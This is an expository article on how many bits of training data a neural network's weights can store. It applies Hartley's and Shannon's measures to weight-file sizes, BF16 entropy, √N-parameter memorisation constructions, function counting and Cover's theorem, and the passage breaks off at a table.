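# How many bits of training data can a neural network's weights store? Hartley's measure applied to memorisation

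## Hartley's measure and the limit it sets on any memory

The storage capacity of a neural network is the amount of information, in bits, that it can hold about its training data. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the output. The weights hold everything the trained network retains from those examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text, and some repeat passages of it word for word. Calculating the most they could hold relies partly on arithmetic that predates the electronic computer.

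A memory with M states holds at most log₂ M bits, where a state is a configuration that a reader can distinguish from the others. One light switch has two states and holds one bit; a row of eight switches has 2^8 = 256 states and holds eight bits. Experiments on language models have produced figures such as 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter, and their meaning depends on which states the experimenters counted.

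### Hartley's argument

In *Transmission of Information* (1928), the American engineer Ralph Hartley wanted one scale for comparing telegraphs, telephones, picture transmission and television. The everyday meaning of information was too vague for this, so he started from the sender's physical act of picking one of the available symbols and so ruling out the rest. His example is a submarine telegraph operator whose key has three positions, for positive voltage, negative voltage and no voltage. Setting the key twice allows 3^2 = 9 sequences, and setting it n times allows 3^n. With s positions instead of three, there are s^n sequences.

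A ball rolling into one of three pockets could operate the sending key instead of a person. A trained operator at the far end would find the result unintelligible, but the cable would carry it just as well. Hartley therefore set aside what he called psychological factors, meaning the codes and habits of the people at each end, and counted only what the receiver can distinguish. He illustrated this limit with recorder traces from cables of increasing length. The three voltages are easy to tell apart on the shortest cable, harder to tell apart on a longer one, and indistinguishable on the longest. The sender makes the same choices each time, but only those that can be recovered at the other end count.

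The number s^n will not do as the measure itself, because it grows exponentially. With three symbols, the first selection would raise the total by 2 and the tenth by 39,366, although the tenth is no harder to send than the first. Hartley wanted a quantity H that grows in proportion to the number of selections, so that H = Kn for a given system, where K depends only on s. He also wanted two systems to score the same whenever they offer the same number of possible sequences. Suppose one system has s₁ symbols and makes n₁ selections, the other has s₂ and makes n₂, and s₁^n₁ = s₂^n₂. Taking logarithms gives

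n₁ log s₁ = n₂ log s₂,

while equal scores require K₁n₁ = K₂n₂. Dividing one equation by the other leaves K₁/log s₁ = K₂/log s₂. The ratio is the same for every system, so K must be a constant times log s. The constant only fixes the size of the unit, and without it

H = n log s = log s^n.

Hartley's measure is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The Baudot printing telegraph sends each character as five selections between two current values, so it has 2^5 = 32 characters and each carries 5 bits. Counting five choices between two values gives the same result as counting one choice among 32 characters.

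Hartley also argued that a continuously varying voltage carries a finite amount of information. The same issue arises with neural networks, whose weights are in theory real numbers. The voltage can trace infinitely many curves, but no sender controls the curve with complete accuracy, and distortion makes neighbouring curves look alike, so a receiver can tell only a finite number apart. For a picture, he multiplied the number of small squares by the logarithm of the number of brightness levels that one can correctly distinguish in each square.

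Hartley's paper is about transmission. It uses "storage" to mean the energy stored in a circuit's inductances and capacitances, which makes each symbol overlap the next and so slows the line down. The closest Hartley came to discussing a memory was his treatment of the phonograph record. He treated sending a record as one selection from all the records the sender could have chosen, and measured the information in that selection by the logarithm of their number.

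### From messages to memories

The mathematician Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, stated the version for memories. A relay or a flip-flop circuit has two stable positions and can store one bit. N such devices have 2^N possible states between them and can store N bits, since log₂ 2^N = N. A digit wheel in a desk calculator has ten positions and stores log₂ 10 bits, about 3.32. Shannon credited Hartley with the choice of the logarithm and gave an intuitive reason for it as well: two punched cards ought to hold twice as much as one. ("Hartley's storage principle" is a handy label for the memory rule, but the phrase is not Hartley's.)

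Later writers call log₂|A| the Hartley function of a finite set A, where |A| is the number of its members. Alfréd Rényi showed that it is the only function with three properties. If f(m) is the information in a choice among m possibilities, then f(mn) = f(m) + f(n) for independent choices, f(m) never falls as m rises, and f(2) = 1. To prove this, note that for any positive whole numbers a and t, there is a whole number k for which 2^k ≤ a^t < 2^(k+1). By the three properties, t·f(a) lies between k and k+1. Since t·log₂ a does too, f(a) and log₂ a differ by at most 1/t. This holds however large t is, so f(a) = log₂ a.

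The Hartley function takes no account of probabilities, which suits a memory whose states are all equally likely. Shannon dealt with the general case by defining the entropy of a random quantity X, whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, as

H(X) = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

Each term in the entropy is the Hartley value of a choice among 1/pᵢ possibilities, weighted by the probability pᵢ. For M possible values, the entropy is at most log₂ M, which it reaches only when all are equally likely. A memory that is nearly always in the same state holds little information, however many other states it could have taken.

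Entropy is also a lower limit on the average codeword length of any code that can be decoded without ambiguity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive this limit from the Kraft inequality, which requires the codeword lengths l₁, l₂, … of any such code to satisfy Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. Giving one message a short codeword therefore lengthens the codewords of others. The average is lowest when a message of probability p gets a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits, which brings the average length to within one bit of the entropy. The quantity log₂(1/p), also written −log₂ p, is the message's codelength under the probabilities in use.

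To relate a memory to what somebody wrote into it takes two random quantities, the data D and the state W. The conditional entropy H(D|W) is the uncertainty about D that remains, on average, for a reader who knows W. The mutual information

I(D;W) = H(D) − H(D|W)

is the part that W removes. It is symmetric, so it also equals H(W) − H(W|D). As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, no processing of W can increase it, which means that a cleverer way of reading a memory will never get out more about D than the state carries.

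Entropy describes a source of messages, not a single message. A source that sends one of two novels has an entropy of at most one bit, however long the novels are. Andrei Kolmogorov thought this probabilistic definition was convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubtful for a novel. To measure the information in a single string, he and others proposed the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops, now called the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string.

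Most strings have no short description. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) binary programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k can have a program that saves more than k bits. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. *A General Theory of Information and Computation* (2016) notes that this counting argument needs no theory of computation, since it holds for functions in general.

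### Two proofs of the storage limit

Suppose a memory has 2^C states, and someone draws a string of n bits at random, with all 2^n strings equally likely. A writer sees the string and puts the memory into one of its states. Later a reader, who sees only the state, has to name the string. Writer and reader may agree on any scheme they like beforehand. Whatever the scheme, the reader names one string for each state, so at most 2^C different strings can ever come out. The reader succeeds only if the string drawn is among them, and the probability of that is at most

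2^C / 2^n = 2^(C−n).

Using random coin tosses does not raise the limit. For any given outcome of the tosses, the reader produces one string per state, so the bound holds for every outcome and therefore on average. *The Category-Theoretic Arithmetic of Information* (2008) expresses the same count in terms of mappings, defining the Hartley entropy of a mapping as the logarithm of the number of distinct outputs it can give. Writing, storing and reading in sequence form a mapping from strings to strings whose Hartley entropy cannot exceed C.

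Exact recovery is a strict test, though, and a memory can be useful without passing it. It may narrow the possibilities, or make the right string more probable than it was. A second proof covers these cases by measuring help in bits of codelength. Let D be random data from any source whose probabilities the reader knows, and let W be the state that the memory ends up in. Without the memory, the reader's average codelength for D is at least H(D), and the best code reaches it. With the memory, the average is at least H(D|W). The expected saving therefore obeys

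expected saving ≤ H(D) − H(D|W) = I(D;W) = H(W) − H(W|D) ≤ H(W) ≤ C.

The step from I(D;W) to H(W) holds because H(W|D) cannot be negative. H(W|D) measures the part of the state that the data do not determine, such as traces of random numbers that the writer used. The last step uses Hartley's bound, which limits the entropy of 2^C states to C bits.

The saving must be relative to the best code one could use without the memory. Compared with a poor code, a reader who only knows something about the source will seem to have stored the data. For example, English text takes fewer bits under a code based on English letter frequencies than under one that treats all letters alike, even if the reader has never seen that text.

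For example, an 8-bit memory has 256 states, but there are 1,024 possible strings of ten random bits. If the memory stores the first eight bits and the reader guesses the other two, the reader gets the whole string right one time in four. This is the maximum the bound allows, 2^(8−10), and the memory saves 8 bits on every string.

A stranger scheme does equally well at exact recovery. Writer and reader agree on 255 favourite strings, give each its own state, and use the one remaining state to mean "something else". When the reader finds that state, the guess is always the same one of the 769 other strings. The reader is right for 256 strings out of 1,024, again one in four. The savings look quite different:

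| | Eight bits stored, two guessed | 255 favourites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of exact recovery | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Saving on a favourite string | 8 bits | 10 bits |
| Saving on any other string | 8 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Average saving | 8 bits | 2.8 bits |

The figure of 0.41 is 10 − log₂ 769. The average of 2.8 bits is also the entropy of the memory's state, which is low because the state is "something else" three times out of four.

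This 8-bit memory saves 10 bits on a favourite string. The limit still holds, because it applies to the average over everything the source might have produced. The reader knew the list of favourites before anyone drew a string, so part of the information about each favourite came from the list and not from the memory. The same can happen with any particular text and memory, so a capacity of C bits does not by itself cap the saving on one text picked out afterwards.

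### Language models and codelength

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the passage's codelength is the sum of its tokens' codelengths. If a passage has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9, their codelengths are 1, 2 and about 0.15 bits, and the passage takes about 3.15 bits.

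Hartley's measure is the special case in which a model gives every possible outcome the same probability. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens as a baseline. If all of them were equally likely at every step, each token would take log₂ 100,277 bits, or about 16.6. Any model that has learned something about the language needs fewer bits per token on ordinary text.

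Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to turn a sequence into binary digits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four-letter sequence AIXI. The coder begins with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The letter A has probability 0.45 and gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides this interval among the possible second letters, and I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After narrowing the interval in the same way for the last two letters, the coder writes enough binary digits to specify a range that lies wholly inside it. For AIXI, these digits are 0101010.

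The width of the final interval is the product of the letters' probabilities, which is the probability of the whole sequence. Each binary digit halves the range that the number specifies, so an interval of width p needs about log₂(1/p) digits. To decode, the receiver runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way, finds the first letter from the part that contains the number, and repeats this within that part for each later letter. *Information Capacity* (2025), which compares language models by text compression, puts the overhead at about one bit for the whole sequence plus a small rounding term. Delétang and colleagues call the rounding term negligible on ordinary 32- or 64-bit arithmetic. In practice, one can therefore compute codelengths directly from the probabilities without producing the compressed file.

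Delétang and colleagues also tested the method at scale, using Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Random bytes grew slightly, to 103.2% of their original size, as expected, because few random strings have a shorter description.

The 8.9% excludes the model's weights, which the receiver needs to decode the file. When Delétang and colleagues added the weights, at two bytes per parameter, the total came to about fourteen times the size of the original text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also says the weights should be counted, but adds that their size becomes negligible when one model compresses a very large volume of text. That is reasonable when the goal is to compress files, but the size of the weights still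 matters for working out what a network has stored, because the weights are the memory.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average codelength on the training text, so a language model in training is learning to encode that text in fewer bits. In the terms of the second proof, D is the training text, W is the trained weights, and the reader is the network, which turns weights into predictions by a fixed procedure. (Two weight settings that give identical predictions count as one state for this reader, which is why some researchers count functions instead of weight settings.) On average, the weights can lower the codelength of the training text by at most log₂ of the number of states they can take, compared with the best code available without them.

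Nobody knows the true probabilities of real text, so nobody can find the best code for it that doesn't use the weights. Experimenters who want a clean measurement train networks on random strings instead. We can set an upper limit on the number of states without an experiment, because a computer stores each weight as a finite number of binary digits.

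## Counting bit patterns: the bound from the size of the weight file

If a network has P parameters and the number format uses b bits for each, the weight file is a row of bP switches with 2^(bP) possible patterns. By Hartley's rule, it holds at most

log₂ 2^(bP) = bP bits.

The file-size bound for a model with 8 billion parameters in a 16-bit format is 8 × 10⁹ × 16 bits, which is 128 gigabits or 16 gigabytes (GB). Anyone can read it off the size of the file without knowing anything about the training data or the training process. Storing the same weights in a 32-bit format would double the bound, but the network would not necessarily hold twice as much training data.

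Both proofs of the storage limit apply here, with C = bP. Suppose someone trains the 8-billion-parameter model on tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,277. Each token carries 16.6 bits, so the weights can hold at most 7.7 billion tokens, slightly less than one per parameter. Ordinary text takes fewer bits per token, so the bound allows more tokens of it.

### What the reader has besides the weights

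The bound covers only the weights. Getting text out of them also requires a program that implements the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections. It requires a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and usually a prompt, which is the text the model continues. Some systems also use a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the program searches for passages related to the prompt.

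The source code, tokenizer, prompt and retrieval store can all carry information about the training data. A programmer could paste a poem into the source code. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the most frequent character strings in a sample of text, so a single token for a long name suggests that the name was common in that sample. A prompt that contains the first half of a document supplies that half and often provides clues to the rest. A retrieval store may contain the training documents, which the system can then quote regardless of its weights.

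Let S be everything the reader has besides the weights. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(D; W, S) = I(D;S) + I(D;W|S).

The last term is the information that the weights add for a reader who already has S. It cannot exceed bP, but the sum can. The file-size bound therefore limits what the whole system reveals about the data only when I(D;S) is zero. Otherwise, one can either measure only what the weights add to S or count S as part of the memory. With the second method, a model with a 16 GB weight file and a 100 GB retrieval store has a bound of 116 GB.

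### How evenly trained weights use their patterns

A weight file could reach the bound only if all its patterns were equally likely, and trained weights fall well short of that. Most recent language models use the BF16 format, which divides its 16 bits into 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa. The value of a weight is

±1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127),

where the digits after the point are binary. The nearest BF16 number to 0.02, for example, is 1.28125 × 2^(−6), with 121 in the exponent field and 36 in the mantissa field (36/128 = 0.28125). The exponent fixes the size of the number to within a factor of two, and the mantissa picks one of 128 evenly spaced values in that range.

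Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, computed the entropy of the sign, exponent and mantissa fields in the weight matrices of several language models from how often each value occurred. The sign and mantissa fields had almost the maximum entropy for their number of bits. The 8-bit exponent field had only about 2.6 bits of entropy, and only about 40 of its 256 possible values occurred.

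The reason is that BF16 exponents cover magnitudes from about 10^(−38) to 10^38, while most of the weights in a network lie within a few factors of two of each other. For numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 30% have a magnitude between 1/2 and 1, 27% between 1 and 2, 19% between 1/4 and 1/2, and 10% between 1/8 and 1/4. All the numbers in each range share one exponent, so the exponent's entropy is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all the ranges, where p is the fraction of numbers in a range. This comes to 2.545 bits, the same figure that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give in *LCT*. Doubling every number raises every exponent by one and leaves the entropy the same. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) puts the exponent's entropy between 1.6 and 2.67 bits for bell-curve weights of any width.

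Zhang and colleagues used this to shrink model files without losing any information. They gave frequent exponents short codewords and left the sign and mantissa as they were. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, went from 16.06 GB to 11.24 GB, or 11.20 bits per weight. Across fifteen models, the result ranged from 10.87 to 11.49 bits per weight.

Later measurements are similar. *ZipServ* (2026) reports exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three models, with the seven most common exponents covering more than 95% of the weights. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found about 11 to 12 bits of entropy per BF16 weight in models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Among the smaller formats it tested, plain 4-bit numbers had an entropy as little as a tenth of the space they took up, because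 a few values accounted for most of the weights. Formats that rescale the weights in small groups took only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much space as their entropy.

These figures treat each weight separately, so a compressor that used patterns among neighbouring weights might do better. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) tested this for exponents. Treating two neighbouring exponents as one symbol lowered the entropy by 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent, and treating four as one lowered it by 0.016 to 0.429 bits. The mantissa, which takes up most of the compressed file, had an entropy of about 6.97 bits out of a possible 7.

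Lossless compression tightens the file-size bound. If a compressor reliably reduces trained files to 11.2 bits per weight, their entropy is no higher than that, so the weights carry at most 11.2 bits per weight about anything. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this lowers the limit from 128 gigabits to about 90.

Much of what remains may have nothing to do with the training data. Weights start out as random numbers, which are almost as hard to compress as trained weights. Zhu and colleagues filled a gigabyte with random BF16 numbers drawn from a bell curve and ran several compressors on it. Zhang and colleagues' method compressed it to 10.8 bits per number, and ZipNN, an older compressor for model files, to 10.6. The random file shrank slightly more than Llama-3.1-8B did, although it contained no training data. In the terms of the second proof, all of its entropy belongs to H(W|D), the part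 of the state that the data do not determine.

Zhu and colleagues also compressed the weights of a 162-million-parameter language model during training. The compression ratio was 1.4382 at step 2 and the same at step 3,350, near the end of the run. But this was the highest ratio their method could reach at the setting they used, so a further fall in entropy would not have changed it.

A file's compressed size is an upper limit on the information in it, and may be far above the true amount. The random file is an example. Its numbers came from a standard generator started with the seed 0, so a few lines of code could recreate all of them, and the file's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. The compressors still left it at about two thirds of its original size.

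### Memorising N points with about √N parameters

Some theorems seem to contradict the file-size bound. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a network with only about √N parameters can memorise N labelled points, meaning that it outputs the right label for every point. With two classes, N labels can carry N bits. A network that stored a million such labels in about a thousand parameters would therefore hold about a thousand bits per parameter, far more than fit in a 16-bit number.

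The networks in the theorem consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The points must lie within a distance r of the origin and at least δ apart. A theorem by Eduardo Sontag implies that without some such condition, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to N.

The construction has three stages. The first projects all the points onto a line. A badly chosen direction could bring two distant points almost together, but each pair of points rules out only a small share of the possible directions, and there are only about N²/2 pairs. Some direction therefore works for all of them, shrinking no distance by more than a factor of about N²√d. After rescaling, the points are at least 2 apart and lie between 0 and

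R = 10rN²√(πd)/δ.

Rounding their positions down to whole numbers still leaves them all different, so about log₂ R bits are enough to identify a point.

In the second stage, the network's designer sorts the points by position and splits them into about √(N log N) groups of neighbours, each with about √(N/log N) points. The weights store two long whole numbers for each group. One, u, is a string of the group's rounded positions, and the other, w, is a string of their labels in the same order. Given a position x, this part of the network finds x's group and passes on x with that group's u and w. It needs only a few units per group.

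Suppose a group has points at 5.2, 9.7 and 12.4, with labels 2, 1 and 3. Rounded down and written in four bits each, the positions are 0101, 1001 and 1100. Joining them gives u, which is 010110011100, or 1,436 in decimal. Joining the labels, written in two bits each, gives w, which is 100111, or 39.

The third stage reads u one block of bits at a time until it finds a block whose value is within 1 of x, then outputs the corresponding block of w. For x = 9.7, the first block, 0101 (5), fails and the second, 1001 (9), matches, so the stage outputs the second block of w, 01, which is the correct label.

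ReLU units cannot extract a binary digit directly. Vardi and colleagues adapted Matus Telgarsky's method, which repeatedly applies a triangle-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of its input range and falls back to 0 over the second. Each application lets a few units extract another binary digit, so the number of layers grows with the number of bits to extract.

The finished network is at most 12 units wide. If R and C grow no faster than a fixed power of N, its depth and parameter count are both of order √(N log N), not counting the d parameters that any network needs to take in d numbers.

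### The same bits in fewer, longer numbers

The saving in parameters comes entirely from the length of the numbers. A group's two integers take √(N/log N) × (log₂ R + log₂ C) bits between them, and there are √(N log N) groups. In total they take

√(N log N) × √(N/log N) × (log₂ R + log₂ C) = N(log₂ R + log₂ C) bits.

For example, a million points in 100 dimensions, with two classes and r/δ = 1,000, form about 4,460 groups of 224 points. R is about 1.8 × 10^17, so a position takes 58 bits and each u is about 13,000 bits long, enough to fill more than 800 ordinary 16-bit weights. Over all the groups, the long integers total 59 million bits, of which only 1 million are labels. The other 58 million are addresses that the network uses to find the right label for a given point.

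The network is therefore well within the file-size bound, and no design can exceed it. N points with two classes have 2^N possible labellings. A network that can fit all of them needs a different function for each, and therefore a different setting of its weights, so bP must be at least N however the designer divides up the bits.

Vardi and colleagues turned this count into a lower bound on precision. They define a network's bit complexity B as the number of bits in its longest weight, and they count only the W nonzero weights, which may connect any units. Each weight takes B bits for its value and up to 2 log₂ W bits for the two units it connects. There are therefore at most 2^O(WB + W log W) different networks, and these can produce every labelling of at most about WB + W log W points. To produce every labelling of N points, networks with N^(1−ε) parameters, for ε between 0 and 1/2, thus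 need weights with roughly N^ε bits.

The W log W term is another case of information stored outside the weight values. If a designer chooses the connections to suit the data, the connections store information too. If the architecture is fixed, this term disappears and the file-size bound remains.

They also proved that roughly this many bits are enough. To keep the weights to about B bits, they split the data into N/B² subsets of B² points. The three-stage construction memorises each subset with about B parameters of about B bits each. They then chain the small networks together so that each adds the correct label for its own points and zero for all others. The chain has about N/B² × B = N/B parameters. For 100 million points with two classes, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the trade-off looks like this:

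| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | 100,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Using more than √N bits per weight doesn't reduce the number of parameters any further, because an older theorem shows that ReLU networks with W parameters can produce every two-class labelling of at most about W² points, even with unlimited precision. Capping each weight at 16 bits puts the network back near the top row, where the number of parameters has to grow almost in proportion to N.

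A network also needs many layers to unpack long weights. Vardi and colleagues found that a network with depth limited to about L, for any L up to √N, needs about N/L parameters to memorise N points, again leaving out logarithmic factors. A shallow network therefore gains little from very precise weights.

### The same accounting for transformers

Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture, which applies the same weights at every position in a text and combines information across positions in self-attention layers. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved a matching result for transformers in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*. Given N sequences of n tokens, with one label per sequence, a transformer can memorise all the labels with about √N parameters. The sequence length n has almost no effect on the number of parameters needed.

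Their transformer first turns each token into a number, using ordinary layers that treat every token separately. A single self-attention layer then averages these numbers over the sequence. Kajitsuka and Sato choose the numbers so that different sequences have different averages, which makes the average a kind of serial number for the sequence. Further ordinary layers look up the label, much as in Vardi and colleagues' construction. (Averages ignore word order, so the theorem assumes that two sequences have the same label if they contain the same tokens in a different order and end in the same one.)

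Kajitsuka and Sato counted the bits themselves. About √N parameters with about √N bits each make about N bits, and the 2^N possible two-class labellings require at least N. They also considered the case where every token in every sequence has its own label, which gives nN labels. Their transformer then uses about √(nN) parameters with about √(nN) bits each. They could prove that this number of parameters is close to the minimum only for a simplified form of attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. The question is open for standard attention, but it doesn't affect the total number of bits needed. If the tokens are all different, there are 2^(nN) two-class labellings, and these require nN bits in any architecture.

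Limiting the precision of the weights has the same effect in transformers as in ReLU networks. With about N^ε bits per weight, the transformer construction needs about N^(1−ε) parameters to memorise one label for each of N sequences.

Very small networks may also need very exact inputs. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) asked how many parameters a ReLU network needs to label N points in d dimensions correctly even when the inputs move slightly. The permitted movement is a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. About √N parameters are still enough when ρ is below 1/(5N√d), a limit that shrinks as the dataset grows. If d is about √N and ρ is a fixed fraction such as 1/2, their lower bound on the number of parameters is proportional to N rather than √N.

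All these results about small networks are existence proofs. Someone who already has the data computes the long integers and writes them into the weights. Vardi and colleagues left open whether ordinary training could find such a solution.

One experiment seems at first to show that trained transformers can beat linear storage. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest network that could give the right object for every subject and relation. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For the largest dataset, the attention and feed-forward layers had just 4,617 parameters.

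Those layers were a tiny part of the network, however. Every subject, object and relation had its own token, and each token had an embedding, a list of adjustable numbers as long as the network is wide. The largest dataset had 16,640 entities and 3 relations. At a width of 19, their embeddings add about 316,000 parameters, about 99% of the total. The objects contain 49,920 × log₂ 16,640 bits, or about 700,000, which is roughly 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues did this calculation for all their datasets. At the six largest sizes, the measured capacity was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter and seemed to be levelling off, at about an eighth of the file-size bound for 16-bit weights.

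## Counting the functions a network can compute

The file-size bound counts every bit pattern of the weight file as a separate state. Most users of a network only supply inputs and look at the outputs, so for them the number of states in Hartley's rule is the number of different functions the network can compute.

The number of functions a network can compute can be far smaller than the number of bit patterns its weights can hold. A threshold neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and an adjustable bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs it has three parameters, which take up 48 bits in a 16-bit format and have about 280 trillion possible patterns. If each input is 0 or 1, there are four input combinations and therefore 16 possible functions, of which the neuron can compute 14. The two it cannot compute are "exactly one input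 is 1" and its opposite. Someone who sees only the neuron's inputs and outputs can therefore get at most log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits from it.

### Weight changes that leave the function unchanged

In larger networks, different settings of the weights can give the same function. Swapping two hidden units (units between the input and the output) in the same layer, together with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 hidden units has 1,000! equivalent orderings. With ReLU units, doubling all the weights leading into a unit, along with its bias, and halving all the weights leading out of it also leaves the function unchanged.

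These symmetries account for a small share of the bits. In a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden ReLU units and 1,000 outputs, the 2 million weights take up 32 million bits in BF16. The orderings of the hidden units account for at most log₂ 1,000!, or about 8,500 bits. Doubling and halving change only the 8-bit exponents, so they account for at most 8 bits per unit, or 8,000 in all. Together, the orderings and rescalings account for at most about 0.05% of the file.

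The two-input neuron loses much more because it has few inputs to try and gives only yes-or-no answers. A language model outputs probabilities, and a reader who records them to many digits could probably detect most small changes in a weight. For that reader, there may be almost as many functions as bit patterns. A reader who sees only the most probable next token would distinguish fewer functions. The count therefore depends on which inputs the reader can try and how precisely they record the outputs.

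### From computer memory to networks

Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques (1985), in *Information capacity of the Hopfield model*, defined the capacity of any form of memory as the logarithm of the number of cases it can distinguish. Abu-Mostafa (1989), in *Information Theory, Complexity, and Neural Networks*, explained this starting with ordinary random-access memory. Treating the whole contents of a chip as a single message gives the same count as for Shannon's flip-flops, so 1,024 one-bit locations hold 1,024 bits. The definition also works for memories without separate locations.

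A Hopfield network is such a memory. It has N neurons, each in the state +1 or −1, and every neuron receives a weighted signal from every other. A neuron becomes +1 if its signals add up to more than its threshold and −1 if they add up to less. To read the network, we set the neurons to a pattern and observe which pattern follows. Two sets of weights and thresholds count as different if they produce different results from at least one starting pattern.

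Each neuron in a Hopfield network computes a threshold function of the others. There are about 2^(N²) threshold functions of N binary inputs, so N neurons can compute at most about 2^(N³) combinations of them. The weights are symmetric (the weight from neuron i to neuron j equals the weight from j to i), so the neurons' functions are not independent. The number of distinguishable networks is still 2^(aN³), where a approaches a constant as N grows. Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques therefore put the capacity at order N³ bits. The network has about N²/2 weights, so its capacity per weight grows in proportion to N. Abu-Mostafa called this way of storing information impractical, because the reader has to observe which patterns lead to which and then decode the message from that.

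Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, made the same count for layered networks of threshold neurons. Their capacity C is log₂ of the number of functions from binary inputs to binary outputs that the network can compute as its weights vary, which is the function-count capacity. For layers of n₁, n₂, …, n_L neurons, where n₁ is the number of inputs, they proved that

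C ≈ Σ min(n₁, …, n_k) · n_k · n_(k+1), summed over k from 1 to L−1.

C is at most the sum whenever every layer before the output has at least four neurons. It is also at least a fixed fraction of the sum if no layer is too small compared with the logarithm of the sizes of later layers.

The formula adds up the bits that each neuron contributes. A neuron with n inputs that can receive S different input patterns computes at most about S^n different functions on them, so it contributes at most about n log₂ S bits. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs, hidden layers of 200 and 500 neurons, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has 1,000 inputs and can receive 2^1,000 patterns, so it contributes up to a million bits, and the layer up to 200 million. The layer's 200 neurons can pass on at most 2^200 patterns, so each neuron in the second hidden layer contributes up to 200 × 200 =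 40,000 bits, and the layer up to 20 million. The output neuron has 500 inputs but also receives at most 2^200 patterns, so it adds up to 500 × 200 = 100,000 bits. The total is at most about 220.1 million bits.

Adding up the neurons could overstate the count, because a later layer might hide differences between earlier ones. Baldi and Vershynin showed that almost no differences are hidden in networks with one hidden layer, using a construction they call multiplexing. A few of the inputs select one hidden neuron, whose value becomes the network's output. Trying each selection in turn makes it possible to examine all the hidden neurons.

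Baldi and Vershynin argue that training can store at most C/W bits per weight on average in a network with W weights, however precise the weights are, because extra digits that never change an output cannot be detected from outside. The argument is sound, so real-valued weights do not let training store unlimited information. The limit can be very loose, though. For the example network, with 300,500 weights, C/W is about 730 bits per weight, while the file-size bound for 16-bit weights is 16. In general C is at most n₁W, which allows up to n₁ bits per weight, where n₁ is the number of inputs. Both limits apply, so average storage per weight cannot exceed the smaller one.

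### What a single neuron can do with given labels

A writer can use the full function-count capacity only if they are free to choose which function stands for which message. Training data don't allow this choice, because the network has to produce the labels the examples already have. For a single neuron, a theorem associated with the information theorist Thomas Cover gives the exact difference. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) credits the result to several earlier authors and adds Cover's own proof.

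Suppose a neuron has N weights and no bias. (One can treat a bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1.) The K patterns it labels are points in N-dimensional space. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin, and the neuron gives each point one of two labels, depending on which side of the boundary it is on. The points must be in general position, meaning any N of them are linearly independent. For N = 3, this rules out three points on one plane through the origin. Let T(K, N) be the number of labellings, out of 2^K, that some setting of the weights produces.

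Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, finds T by adding one point at a time. Take any labelling of the first K points that the neuron can produce. If one of the boundaries that produce it passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new ones. Otherwise every suitable boundary leaves the new point on the same side, and the old labelling leads to only one. The extra labellings are thus those that a boundary through the new point can produce. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point uses up one degree of freedom, so there are T(K, N−1) of them, and

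T(K+1, N) = T(K, N) + T(K, N−1).

This is the addition rule of Pascal's triangle. A single point can have either label, so T(1, N) = 2, and repeated use of the rule gives

T(K, N) = 2 × Σ (K−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N−1.

With three weights and four points, the result is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which matches the two-input neuron with a bias. For other numbers of points, three weights give:

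| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings the neuron can produce | Function-count capacity on these points |
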